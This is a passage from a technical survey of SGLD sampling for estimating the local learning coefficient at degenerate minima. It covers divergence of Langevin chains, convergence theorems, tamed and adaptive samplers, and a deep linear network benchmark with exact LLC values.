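$$\lVert\nabla\log\pi(w_1)-\nabla\log\pi(w_2)\rVert \le \alpha\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert \quad\text{for all } w_1, w_2.$$

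In words, moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most $\alpha$ times that distance, anywhere in weight space. The total curvature therefore never exceeds $\alpha$, so one step size can be small enough everywhere.

Other theorems use a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far out the chain has gone. They assume a function $V(w)\ge1$ with bounded second derivatives and a constant $C$ such that

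$$\lVert\nabla V(w)\rVert^2 + \lVert\nabla\log\pi(w)\rVert^2 \le C\,V(w) \quad\text{for all } w.$$

A function with bounded second derivatives grows at most quadratically, so this condition also forbids a gradient that grows faster than linearly.

Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks violate both conditions. Each output of an $N$-layer linear network is a sum of products of $N$ weights, one from each layer. Squaring the error doubles the degree, so the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights. If the inputs come from a distribution with a density, the highest-degree terms cancel with probability zero. The gradient therefore has degree $2N-1$, so it is linear only when $N=1$, which is ordinary linear regression. In the toy network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the slope along the line $a=b=s$ is $2s(s^2-1)$, which grows like $s^3$. The pull towards $w^*$ adds only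 a linear term, so the growth remains cubic.

Multiplying weights together produces both degeneracy and fast gradient growth, but either can occur without the other. The loss $w_1^2$ in two weights has a degenerate minimum and a Lipschitz gradient, while $w^2+w^4$ has an ordinary minimum and a gradient that grows too fast to be Lipschitz. How far the lemma extends beyond linear networks depends on the architecture. If a normalisation step follows a layer, doubling all of that layer's weights leaves the output unchanged, so the loss does not grow in that direction. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore claim a proof only for certain models, and say the assumptions are unlikely to fit degenerate landscapes in general.

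### How one large step starts a runaway

A one-dimensional quartic shows what goes wrong. Let $n\beta L(w) = w^4/2$, with no pull and exact gradients, so that the SGLD update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \epsilon w^3 + \sqrt\epsilon\,\xi.$$

Without the noise, a step multiplies $w$ by $1-\epsilon w^2$. Once $|w|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2/\epsilon}$, this factor falls below −1, and the chain jumps across the minimum to a point farther from it, where the gradient is larger. For $\epsilon=0.01$ the threshold is 14.1. From $w=15$ the next positions are −18.75, 47.2, −1,002 and about ten million, and the sixth step overflows single-precision arithmetic.

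Samples from the target rarely go beyond 2. To get from zero to the threshold in one step, the noise would have to be $\sqrt2/\epsilon = 141$ standard deviations from its mean. Several smaller kicks in a row are less improbable but still hopeless in practice. The probability is not zero, however, and over an unlimited run that is enough. Mattingly, Stuart and Higham proved in 2002, as Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009) recount in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, that for any fixed step size

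$$P\left(|w_k| \ge 2^k/\sqrt\epsilon \ \text{ for all } k\ge1\right) > 0.$$

To see why, suppose that $|w_k|$ has passed $2^k/\sqrt\epsilon$. Then $\epsilon w_k^2$ is at least 4, so the gradient step at least triples the distance from zero. Doubling it would be enough for $|w_{k+1}|$ to pass $2^{k+1}/\sqrt\epsilon$, so the noise can prevent that only with a draw of more than $2^k/\epsilon$ standard deviations. The chance of such a draw shrinks so fast as $k$ grows that, with positive probability, none ever occurs.

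A chain that keeps returning to the region around zero gets a new chance to escape on each visit, so it eventually escapes. Such a chain is transient, so it has no stationary distribution, not even one that approximates the target. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, Roberts and Tweedie found in 1996 that Langevin sampling with exact gradients fails to converge for a class of polynomial log-densities with degenerate critical points.

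The waiting time depends strongly on the step size. At $\epsilon=0.1$, reaching the threshold from zero in a single step requires a noise draw of 14 standard deviations. At $\epsilon=0.5$ it requires 2.8, and a draw that large occurs about once in 200 steps.

The chain can become unstable more easily around some degenerate minima. In the quartic, it has to climb high up a steep wall to reach the threshold. For $u^2v^2$, the curvature in $v$ is $2u^2$, and the chain becomes unstable where $|u|$ exceeds about $\sqrt{2/(\epsilon n\beta)}$. This happens even on the valley floor, where the excess loss is zero, so the chain can wander there without climbing. Only the pull and the short run keep it away. At the settings Lau and colleagues used for deep linear networks, the valley of the toy network becomes unstable near $a=33$, while the noise moves a weight only about 0.05 over the whole run. The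 threshold may be much closer in a wide network, because the curvature along a steep direction sums contributions from many weights.

### Averages that diverge while typical runs converge

Shrinking the step does not fully solve the problem. Hutzenthaler and colleagues divided a fixed time $T$ into $N$ steps and let $N$ grow. For the quartic, each simulated path converges to the path of the true diffusion, but the average of $|w_N|^p$ over all possible runs grows without limit for every $p\ge1$. The probability of a runaway falls roughly exponentially in a power of $N$, but its size grows doubly exponentially, so the rare runaways dominate the average. Hitchcock and Hoogland summarise this theorem as divergence whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. Their summary is broader than the theorem, which covers one-dimensional processes, requires the gradient to grow like $|w|^b$ for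 some $b>1$, and shows that the moments diverge rather than the typical path.

Someone who runs a finite number of chains will rarely see those runaways. *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients* (Hutzenthaler and Jentzen, 2009) proves that the average over $N^2$ chains converges to the right answer, even though the expected value of each chain diverges. For the quartic started at zero, a chain can run away only if the accumulated noise leaves a range of width proportional to $\sqrt{N/T}$. Otherwise it stays within twice the largest excursion of the noise. The probability of leaving that range is exponentially small, so as $N$ grows, $N^2$ chains soon contain no runaways. In their simulation with $T=1$, the correct average of $w^2$ was about 0.453, and the estimate was 0.517 with two steps, 0.429 with 16 and 0.454 with 512.

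This theorem is the best available reason to trust short runs on a fast-growing loss, but it covers only one dimension and a fixed length of time. It also requires the curvature of the loss to have a lower limit, and the toy network's does not. At $a=b=s$, the curvature in the direction that raises $a$ and lowers $b$ equally is $1-s^2$, which falls without limit as $s$ grows. A many-dimensional version of the theorem with the same condition would still not cover deep linear networks.

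Finite answers can also be wrong. Hutzenthaler and colleagues simulated a related equation in which the noise grows with the distance from zero. Each simulation averaged 100,000 chains of 1,000 steps. At one noise level the correct value was 1.54, but five of their ten simulations returned "not a number" and the other five gave between 0.51 and 0.55. At a lower noise level, where the correct value was 1.24, all ten gave finite answers that agreed with one another but were far too low, between 0.66 and 0.74. SGLD's injected noise has constant size, so it need not produce errors this large, although its mini-batch noise can grow with distance from $w^*$.

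### A million steps without warning

Baek and Berchuck (2026), in *Safe, Scalable, and Accurate Bayes Posterior Sampling*, encountered this problem in mixed models, which are regression models whose coefficients vary between groups of data. The variances in these models must be positive, so a common trick is to sample their logarithms instead. Their simplified example has one unknown, the logarithm $\theta$ of the standard deviation of 1,000 observations from a normal distribution. The gradient contains $e^{-2\theta}$ and $e^{2\theta}$, so it grows exponentially in both directions, and the chain is transient by the arguments of Roberts and Tweedie.

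In one experiment, SGLD started near the true value and used batches of five. For a very long time, the samples appeared to approximate the posterior well. At step 1,021,459 the chain reached an extreme value, after which the updates became numerically unstable. Degeneracy did not cause this failure, since the posterior has one parameter and an ordinary peak.

The chain was probably less accurate than it looked. Their step size corresponds to $\epsilon \approx 6.3\times10^{-4}$ in the convention used here, so mini-batch noise adds about 63 times as much variance per step as the injected noise. By the formula for a quadratic direction, the chain would then be about ten times as wide as the posterior, though its samples could still be centred correctly. Baek and Berchuck suspect that the mini-batches also made the chain diverge earlier. They add that control variates, which reduce mini-batch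 noise near the centre, can't remove the instability.

LLC chains typically run for thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but a million steps is not a safe margin in general, because the waiting time depends so strongly on the settings. A short run can still be analyzed by comparing it with a chain on an altered loss, which matches the original inside a large ball around $w^*$ but has a gradient that grows only linearly outside it. If the two chains use the same noise and the same batches, they coincide until they first leave the ball. The original chain therefore has the distribution that a convergence theorem would describe for the altered loss, up to an error no larger than the probability of leaving the ball.

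With small steps, the probability of escape can be negligible, so transience alone does little harm to a short run. The bigger problem is that convergence theorems describe the chain after it has had time to spread, and the chains people run are often far too short to spread along nearly flat directions. A steady loss trace is evidence that the chain has not escaped, but poor evidence that it has reached its target distribution.

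### The guarantees that do exist

The best-known positive result does concern sampling. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, bound the 2-Wasserstein distance between the chain and its target, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which one would have to move samples of one distribution to turn them into samples of the other. They then use the bound to show that the chain finds weights with low loss on new data. Up to constants and logarithms, the distance after $k$ steps is at most

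$$(n\beta+d)\left(\delta^{1/4}+\eta^{1/4}\right)k\eta \;+\; \frac{n\beta+d}{\sqrt g}\,\exp\left(-\frac{c\,g\,k\eta}{n\beta(d+n\beta)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of weights, $\eta = \epsilon n\beta/2$, $\delta$ measures the mini-batch noise and $c$ is a constant. The spectral gap $g$ is the rate at which the continuous diffusion forgets its starting point. The second term shrinks as the run gets longer, but the first grows, so one has to choose a long enough run and then a small enough step.

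Their conditions allow any shape of minimum, including degenerate ones, because they restrict the loss mainly far from the origin. One condition is dissipativity, meaning that the gradient pushes distant weights back inwards. The toy network satisfies this because of the Gaussian pull. Its own loss pushes outwards only weakly, since the inner product of the weights with its gradient is $2ab(ab-1)$, which is never below $-\tfrac12$. The toy network fails the other main condition, a globally Lipschitz gradient.

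Even where the conditions hold, the bound is too loose to guarantee that a real run has converged. With a million weights, $n\beta=30$, and $g$ and all unstated constants set to 1, the theorem's recipe needs about $10^{73}$ steps and almost exact gradients to guarantee a distance of 0.1. The true convergence time may be far shorter, but we can't conclude that from the theorem.

Local analyses seem closer to what LLC estimation needs. Hitchcock and Hoogland single out one by Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2017), but it treats SGLD as an optimiser. It studies how the chain reaches and escapes local minima, not which distribution it samples while it is near one.

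Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, prove that a different process converges quickly for neural networks. Their "SGLD" is a continuous-time model of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, in which all the noise comes from the choice of examples and vanishes at a minimum. They multiply the network's output by a large factor so that training requires only small changes to the weights (the lazy regime). The expected excess loss then falls exponentially until the weights first leave a ball around their starting point, and with high probability they never leave. This shows that the process reaches low loss, but a process that settles at a minimum and stops would give an LLC estimate of zero.

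Their conditions do allow some degenerate minima. The main condition is that small changes to the weights can adjust the network's output on each training example independently. With more weights than examples, the minima can then form a smooth surface, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it. The toy network meets this condition at $(1,1)$. The minimum of $u^2v^2$ at the origin, where two valleys cross, doesn't meet it because small changes to $u$ and $v$ there don't change the product $uv$ to first order.

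A newer result keeps the injected noise. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, study continuous-time Langevin dynamics for networks of finite width, with smooth activation functions that are bounded at least in the last hidden layer. The weights start from a Gaussian distribution, and a pull towards the centre of that Gaussian acts throughout. They prove that

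$$\mathbb{E}[L(w_t)] \le \left(\mathbb{E}[L(w_0)] - L_\infty\right)e^{-rt} + L_\infty,$$

with a rate $r$ that does not depend on the temperature and a floor $L_\infty$ that does. They get this rate by never proving that the weights converge to the tempered posterior. The usual proofs do, and their constants deteriorate exponentially as $n\beta$ rises.

This theorem, too, shows only that the loss is low. It gives an upper limit, whereas an LLC estimate requires the average loss itself. Its conditions are also far from those of a localized chain. The theorem of Tsipory and colleagues requires $n\beta$ to be at least of order $n$. In the standard parameterization, the required width grows like $n^2$ with one hidden layer and $n^3$ with more, so 1,000 examples would require roughly a million or a billion units per layer, respectively. One could centre the starting Gaussian on $w^*$, but their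 central inequality involves the average of $e^{c\,n\beta L}$ over that Gaussian, for some positive $c$, and this average is infinite for a linear network with two or more layers. They leave the finite-step version to future work.

### Taming the gradient

If the trouble comes from oversized steps, one can limit the steps. Write $g(w) = \tfrac12(n\beta\nabla L + \gamma(w-w^*))$ for the gradient part of the update. A tamed scheme replaces it with

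$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\epsilon\,g(w)}{1+\epsilon\lVert g(w)\rVert} + \sqrt\epsilon\,\xi,$$

so that the gradient never moves the weights by more than 1 in a single step. In the quartic example, the chain at $w=15$ moves to 14.03 instead of −18.75 and then works its way back. Where the gradient is small, the update hardly changes. Hitchcock and Hoogland list several modifications with the same aim, including a tamed Langevin algorithm that Brosse and others published in 2019, but their own benchmark does not test one.

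In a large network, though, the gradient vector is long even when the chain behaves well. For example, in a quadratic bowl with a million weights, all of curvature 1, at $n\beta=30$ and $\epsilon=5\times10^{-5}$ with exact gradients, $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$ is about 0.14 for typical samples. Taming therefore weakens the gradient everywhere and inflates the LLC estimate by about 15%. Taming each weight by the size of its own gradient would nearly eliminate this effect in the example.

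Truncation limits the region instead of changing the gradient. Hutzenthaler and colleagues mention a method by Milstein and Tretyakov that discards every path that leaves a large sphere. For LLC estimation, one could confine the chain to a ball around $w^*$, where any polynomial loss has a Lipschitz gradient. This would also bring the sampling closer to the setting of Watanabe's theorem, which uses a compact set. With $\gamma=1$ and a million nearly flat directions, typical samples lie about 1,000 from $w^*$, so a smaller ball would cut off most of the distribution and become part of the definition of the region.

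Other remedies change more of the algorithm. MALA adds an accept-or-reject step that makes the target distribution stationary again, but this step normally needs the full dataset. Baek and Berchuck use mirror Langevin dynamics, which takes its steps in transformed coordinates suited to a constrained parameter such as a variance. This requires a convex function that becomes infinite at the boundary of the allowed set, and unconstrained network weights have no such boundary. None of these changes would make a chain spread faster along flat directions.

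### Which region does a finite chain explore?

SGLD can recover known LLCs in deep linear networks, where the standard theorems provably do not apply. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider this success an open theoretical problem, and see the chain's "effective support", the region it explores in practice, as the central issue. They expect convergence to be provable on compact sets, but note that this would not explain their experiments, where nothing confines the weights to a compact set.

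In a quadratic bowl, the curvature cutoffs set by the pull toward $w^*$ and by the length of the run determine which directions the chain can explore. At a degenerate minimum, the curvature changes as the chain moves, so those directions also depend on its path so far. A useful theorem would describe the distribution of a chain that starts at $w^*$ and stops long before its position becomes independent of that starting point, and would relate the average loss over that distribution to $\lambda$.

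## Which samplers recover the right answer where it is known?

No theorem guarantees that a sampler will measure the LLC correctly at a degenerate minimum, so researchers test samplers on losses whose LLC they can calculate. The exact calculation involves an algebraic procedure called resolution of singularities, which is intractable for most networks, but in 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for deep linear networks of any depth and width. A deep linear network computes only what a single matrix could, but with two or more layers its loss has degenerate minima, and the network can be as large as a language model.

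### The exact LLC of a small network

Suppose a network multiplies its input by $N$ matrices in turn, each $d \times d$, and has to reproduce a target matrix of rank $r$. Many settings of the weights do this perfectly, and they don't all have the same LLC. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest value among them. With equal widths it simplifies to

$$\lambda_{\min} = \frac{r(2d-r)}{2} + \frac{(N+1)(d-r)^2 + a(N-a)}{4N},$$

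where $a$ is the remainder when $d-r$ is divided by $N$. The first term is half the number of ordinary quadratic directions. The second comes from the part of the network whose output has to be zero.

For two layers of width 2 and a target of zero, $N = d = 2$ and $r = a = 0$. The formula then gives an LLC of $3 \times 4/8 = 1.5$, whereas an ordinary minimum with eight weights would have an LLC of 4. At width 1, the remainder is 1 and the formula gives 1/2, which is correct because the excess loss is then $u^2v^2$.

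The width-2 network outputs zero whenever $W_2W_1 = 0$, which can happen in several ways:

| Optimal weights | Directions with positive curvature | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Both matrices zero | 0 | 1.5 |
| One zero, the other of rank 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both of rank 1, with product zero | 3 | 1.5 |
| One zero, the other invertible | 4 | 2 |

In the last two rows, the LLC is half the number of curved directions, so the Hessian would give the right answer. In the first row, the Hessian is zero and the loss is quartic. Several families of solutions meet at that point, as the two valleys of $u^2v^2$ do at the origin.

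Hitchcock and Hoogland call optimal weights "special" if every layer, and every product of consecutive layers, has the lowest rank that the target allows. These are the most degenerate optimal weights, and Aoyagi's formula gives their LLC. "Generic" weights are arbitrary optimal weights. Their LLC can be calculated from the ranks of all products of consecutive layers, using a result of Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi. This calculation requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limits these tests to networks of about 10,000 weights.

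### Early tests with a lower bound

Lau and colleagues tested SGLD on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Furman and Lau describe tests of the same size in more detail. They chose the number of layers, the widths and the weights at random, and with probability one half replaced a layer with one of random lower rank. The network itself generated the labels, so its weights were optimal. The SGLD estimates agreed well with Aoyagi's values across several orders of magnitude, including when they first had to find the minimum by training.

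However, Aoyagi's formula gives only a lower bound on the LLC at randomly generated weights. Furman and Lau expected the bound to be close to the LLC but did not know this. In the small network above, where one matrix is zero and the other invertible, the bound is 1.5 but the LLC is 2. A sampler whose estimate was 25% too low there would match the bound and appear perfect. The early tests therefore show that SGLD gets the scale of the LLC right in very large networks, which is far more than counting weights would achieve, but they can't rule out errors of tens of per cent.

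### Five ways to take a step

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this uncertainty by generating weights whose LLC they knew exactly. They compared plain SGLD with four other samplers, two that adapt the step size and two that use momentum.

RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD gives each weight its own step size. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, took the idea from RMSProp, a training algorithm. In the benchmark's version, a step goes as follows:

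1. Compute the mini-batch gradient $g$.
2. For each weight $i$, update a running average of the squared gradient, $v_i \leftarrow b\,v_i + (1-b)\,g_i^2$, with $b$ slightly below 1.
3. Set that weight's step size to $\epsilon_i = \epsilon/(\sqrt{v_i}+s)$, where the small constant $s$ prevents division by zero.
4. Make the usual SGLD move with $\epsilon_i$ in place of $\epsilon$ in the gradient, the pull and the noise.

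In a quadratic bowl whose axes line up with the weights, the typical gradient for a weight with curvature $h_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{h_i}$. This holds both for the part due to displacement and for mini-batch noise of the usual size ($\sigma^2 = h$). The step size $\epsilon_i$ is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{h_i}$, so if curvatures range over a factor of a million, the products $\epsilon_i h_i$ that govern stability and speed range over only a factor of a thousand. The required chain length shrinks accordingly, as long as the pull is weak.

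The Adam-like variant also replaces the gradient in the move with a running average of recent gradients. In both variants, the actual step size differs from the nominal step size $\epsilon$. With batches of 500, a weight of curvature 1 and noise of the usual size, $\sqrt{v_i}$ is about 0.045, so the actual step is about 22 times the nominal one. Comparing samplers at the same nominal $\epsilon$ would therefore make no sense, but the width of the range of $\epsilon$ over which each one works is informative.

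Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the weights a velocity $p$. Hitchcock and Hoogland print the update as

$$p \leftarrow (1-\alpha)p - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\left(n\beta\nabla L_{\text{batch}} + \gamma(w-w^*)\right) + \sqrt{2\alpha\epsilon}\,\xi, \qquad w \leftarrow w + p,$$

where $\alpha$ is a friction coefficient. A push now lasts for about $1/\alpha$ steps, so the chain spreads faster along shallow directions. The stochastic-gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) also adjusts the friction during the run. It raises $\alpha$ when the weights move faster than they should, which happens when mini-batches add noise, and lowers it when they move too slowly.

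The printed updates probably contain errors. For small steps, the SGHMC update above settles at a variance of $2/H$ in a quadratic direction with total curvature $H$, which is twice the correct value and would double the LLC estimate. Changing the gradient factor from $\epsilon/2$ to $\epsilon$ would correct this. The thermostat's friction update uses the length of $p$ where it should use the squared length. Since the reported estimates are accurate, either the code differs from the printed version or short chains offset the doubling.

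### The benchmark at special weights

The main comparison covers four sizes of network, with 100 randomly generated problems for each:

| Class (approximate weights) | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 |
| 1M | 2–20 | 100–1,000 |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 |

The target's rank is a random number between zero and half the width. A random change of basis in every layer then hides the simple structure of the solution without changing its LLC. The other settings are the same as in the deep linear example at the beginning: a million examples in batches of 500, $\gamma = 1$, $n\beta = n/\log n \approx 72{,}400$, and a single chain of 50,000 steps with the first 90% discarded. Only the sampler and its step size vary.

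Hitchcock and Hoogland score each sampler by the relative error $(\lambda-\hat\lambda)/\lambda$, which is positive for an underestimate, and by the share of runs that end in "not a number". Every sampler reaches an average error of zero at some step size, but many SGLD runs diverge at those step sizes. A diverged run gives no estimate, so the average includes only the remaining runs. These are unlikely to be a random selection, because networks with steeper losses become unstable first.

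The two adaptive samplers are accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They also combine small average errors with less scatter, even excluding settings where 10% or more of the runs fail. Their advantage is clear at 1M and 10M weights, narrower at 100M, and uncertain at 100K.

The preconditioner's advantage may come mainly from automatically setting one step size per layer and per network, rather than from treating individual weights differently. The random change of basis spreads every steep direction over all the weights of a layer, so in a wide layer the running averages $v_i$ should be nearly equal, and the preconditioner should scale all the weights by about the same amount. That would explain why a single nominal $\epsilon$ suits 100 networks with different curvatures, but someone who tunes SGLD separately for one network might gain less from switching to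 the preconditioned sampler.

### Does the order of the estimates survive?

Researchers often care more about whether the LLC rises or falls during training than about its value. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore count the pairs of networks whose estimates are in the same order as their true LLCs. The adaptive samplers again do well over a wider range of step sizes in the larger classes. The order of their estimates becomes reliable at smaller step sizes than the values do, as expected if chains with small steps underestimate every LLC by a similar factor.

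This is a fairly easy test, because the true LLC depends mainly on width. For ranks up to $d/2$, it lies between about $0.25d^2$ and $0.47d^2$ by Aoyagi's formula. The widths in each class span a factor of four or more, so $d^2$ varies at least sixteenfold. Ranking the networks by width alone, without any sampling, would put more than 90% of pairs in the right order.

Width doesn't change during training, and for ten layers of width 1,000, the LLC at special weights ranges only from 275,000 for a target of rank 0 to about 444,000 for rank 500. Ordering networks within that range would better test whether an estimate can follow training. Furman and Lau come closer to this by following deep linear networks through training. The estimated LLC rises each time the network begins to represent a matrix of higher rank.

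### Generic weights change the ranking

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared special and generic weights in networks with two to five layers and widths from 5 to 50. For each sampler, they chose the step size with the best average accuracy. Every sampler's estimates varied more at special weights. SGLD was accurate at generic weights but underestimated the LLC at special ones. Larger steps mostly caused more numerical failures. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated the LLC at generic weights but had at most a mild bias at special ones. The two momentum samplers did best overall.

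A calculation shows how SGLD could underestimate the LLC at special weights. Suppose the network has five layers of width 20 and the target has rank 10. The exact LLC is 180, of which 150 comes from quadratic directions and 30 from the part that must output zero. In that part, the chain starts with five $10 \times 10$ blocks of zeros, up to a change of basis, and the loss depends on the product of all five. At $\epsilon = 5\times10^{-8}$, the noise moves each weight by about 0.05 over 50,000 steps. For inputs of variance 1, the product is so small that it adds about 0.007 to the estimate instead of 30. If the chain sampled the quadratic directions perfectly, it would return about 150, which is 17% too low.

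The step size would have to be about five times larger for the blocks to contribute their share. At that size, mini-batch noise of the usual strength would inflate a direction of curvature 1 by about 70%. Momentum helps because it moves the weights away from zero faster without such large steps. Preconditioning helps most when the target has rank zero, because all the gradients are then tiny at first, which makes the step sizes grow.

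Part of the shortfall at special weights may also come from the finite temperature rather than the sampler. For $u^2v^2$ at the benchmark's settings, the exact estimate is 0.425, 15% below the LLC. The gap may be much smaller in wide networks.

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates at generic weights. They could not calculate the true LLC at generic weights in a large network, so it is unclear which sampler would do best there. At special weights, the adaptive samplers overtake the momentum samplers as networks grow, but the results for plain SGLD show that findings at special weights don't necessarily carry over to generic ones.

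The tuning used the true answers, so good accuracy at the best step size proves little. A wide range of good step sizes is better evidence, because a user who doesn't know the true answer is more likely to choose one.

### Adaptive steps change the distribution

Preconditioning with a fixed matrix leaves the target distribution unchanged. But if the step sizes depend on the current weights, the samples under-represent regions where the steps are larger. Doubling the step size in one region roughly halves the time the chain spends there. The correct algorithm compensates with an extra drift term, $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\Gamma$, where $\Gamma_i = \sum_j \partial G_{ij}/\partial w_j$ and $G$ is the preconditioning matrix. Calculating this term requires second derivatives of the loss and roughly doubles the computation. *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization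 Estimation* (2026) describes the term as essential for sampling the right distribution and says that implementations typically omit it.

Li and colleagues argued that omitting the term with the derivative of $G$ hardly matters when $v_i$ is a running average. The current weights affect $v_i$ only through the newest gradient, whose contribution is scaled by $1-b$, so the derivative is small. They bounded the extra error by a term of order $(1-b)^2/b^3$, which is negligible for $b = 0.99$.

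Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2024), in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, showed where this argument fails. As the step size shrinks, the weights hardly move over the steps included in the running average. Every gradient in the average is then nearly equal to the current one, so all of $G$ depends on the current weights, and differentiating only the newest term misses most of that dependence.

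In one dimension they found the resulting distribution exactly. Without the correction, the process in the limit of small steps is

$$dw = \tfrac12 G(w)\,(\log p)'(w)\,dt + \sqrt{G(w)}\,dB,$$

where $p$ is the target density and $B$ is Brownian motion. In a stationary density $\pi$, the drift and the spreading due to noise have to balance at every point, so $G\pi\,(\log p)' = (G\pi)'$. The solution is $G\pi \propto p$, or

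$$\pi(w) \propto \frac{p(w)}{G(w)}.$$

Since $G$ is large where the gradient is small, the chain avoids the minimum, which is the place it is supposed to explore most.

Rensmeyer and Niggemann confirmed this by sampling a standard normal distribution with exact gradients, using ten million steps of size $10^{-4}$ and $b = 0.9$. Several algorithms produced densities with a deep dip at zero, where the normal distribution has its peak. In terms of the LLC, a standard normal is one quadratic direction and should contribute one half. Their limiting densities imply the following contributions instead:

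| Algorithm | Limiting density relative to the target | Contribution to $\hat\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sampler | constant | 0.50 |
| RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, with the small term of Li and colleagues | $\lvert w\rvert^{0.9}$ | 0.95 |
| The same with no correction | $\lvert w\rvert$ | 1.00 |
| "Monge metric" sampler | $1+w^2$ | 1.00 |
| "Adam SGLD" | $e^{-\lvert w\rvert}$ | 0.24 |

The errors are large, and neither smaller steps nor longer runs would remove them.

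### Does the proof apply to the benchmark's samplers?

The benchmark's RMSProp sampler has no correction term, so its update has the form that Rensmeyer and Niggemann analysed. Its Adam-like sampler differs from the "Adam SGLD" in the table because it also rescales the noise, while "Adam SGLD" only adds an adaptive term to the gradient. In the limit of small steps, the Adam-like sampler's averaged gradient approaches the current gradient, so it should share the RMSProp sampler's bias and overestimate the LLC.

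The proof covers exact gradients, one dimension and vanishing step sizes, whereas the benchmark uses mini-batches, millions of weights and finite step sizes.

The step size matters because the bias depends on how far the chain moves while the running average forms. Li and colleagues reported that their sampler estimated the covariance of a two-dimensional Gaussian, with variances of 0.16 and 1, better than plain SGLD did. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, one of their step sizes, the chain's position becomes nearly independent of where it was about ten steps earlier. Their default average covers about 100 steps, so it hardly depends on where the chain is, and $G$ is nearly constant. In Rensmeyer and Niggemann's runs, by contrast, the average covered about ten steps, and the chain needed thousands to cross the distribution. Both situations can occur at once in a chain around a trained network, with nearly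 constant step sizes along steep directions and biased sampling along shallow ones.

Mini-batch noise also keeps $G$ steady, because it adds to $v_i$ an amount that doesn't depend on the displacement. For one quadratic direction with slow movement, a weak pull and noise of the usual size, the stationary density becomes

$$\pi(x) \propto \sqrt{1 + \frac{B}{n\beta}\,x^2}\;e^{-x^2/2},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $x$ is the displacement in units of the correct standard deviation. At the benchmark's $n\beta$ of 72,400 and batch size of 500, this direction contributes 0.503 instead of 0.5. The missing correction therefore looks too small to explain the overestimates at generic weights, unless the labels in the benchmark had very little noise.

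But with a smaller $n\beta$ of 30 and batches of 1,024, the settings Carroll and colleagues used with plain SGLD, the same formula gives 0.96. The preconditioned samplers did well on the benchmark in a setting where gradient noise hides their bias, so those results don't show that they would be accurate at the smaller values of $n\beta$ common in practice.

Rensmeyer and Niggemann show that multiplying the small term of Li and colleagues by $1/(1-b)$ restores the correct limit, but this requires computing second derivatives. Adapting the step sizes during burn-in and then freezing them would take less computation, since a constant preconditioner needs no correction. The chain would still need time after the freeze to move away from the biased distribution. Frozen step sizes also can't adjust to the changing curvature of a loss like $u^2v^2$.

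In a test with a different purpose, Furman and Lau rescaled two adjacent layers of a small nonlinear network in opposite directions, which leaves its output unchanged, and set a constant preconditioner by hand to match. The LLC estimate stayed the same, up to statistical error, as the scaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. The pull towards $w^*$ is not invariant to this rescaling, so it presumably had little effect on those runs. For an ordinary network, the right scaling is unknown, so nobody can set the preconditioner by hand.

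### A sampler with moves of fixed length

The lattice-based sampler of Mensch and colleagues deals with mini-batch noise differently. Every weight moves by exactly $\sqrt\epsilon$ at each step, either up or down, and the gradient affects only the probabilities. With $g_i$ the $i$-th component of $n\beta\nabla L_{\text{batch}} + \gamma(w-w^*)$, the probability of moving up is

$$\frac12 - \frac{\sqrt\epsilon}{4}\,g_i.$$

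The average move is $-\epsilon g_i/2$, as in SGLD, but a noisy gradient can't make any single move larger, so it can't cause the oversized jumps that make a sampler start to diverge when the loss grows quickly. If the gradient is so large that the formula gives a probability below 0 or above 1, the sampler clips the probability to that range, which introduces some bias.

Mensch and colleagues compared the lattice sampler with SGLD on a linear regression with 20 parameters and 1,000 examples, where the posterior is a Gaussian that is known exactly. They measured the KL divergence between that posterior and a Gaussian fitted to the samples. With batches of eight and the larger of two step sizes, the divergence was 19.9 for SGLD and 6.1 for the lattice sampler. With batches of 32 and the smaller step size, it was 0.087 for SGLD and 0.064 for the lattice sampler, close to the 0.055 that sampling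 error alone would give. When each batch contained the whole dataset, the two samplers were about equally accurate, so the lattice sampler's advantage is specific to noisy gradients. An ordinary Gaussian posterior also can't show how the lattice sampler behaves at a degenerate minimum.

### What linear networks cannot test

Deep linear networks have only a limited kind of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the local codimension, which is the number of weights minus the dimension of the largest family of solutions passing through the point. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on the LLC. The loss $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ has a single solution at the origin, so its codimension is 2, but its LLC is one half instead of 1. No deep linear network has a minimum like this one, which is isolated even though the loss is flat to second order. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge this limitation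 and call for benchmarks with other forms of degeneracy.

The benchmark also starts every chain at an exact solution and draws its data from a model that the network can represent perfectly, conditions that real training does not provide.

Nonlinear networks can also have degeneracies that end abruptly. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every training example, its outgoing weights don't affect the loss until its incoming weights change enough to make the input positive for at least one example. The loss of a deep linear network is a polynomial and has no such abrupt boundaries, so a sampler can pass every test described here without crossing one.

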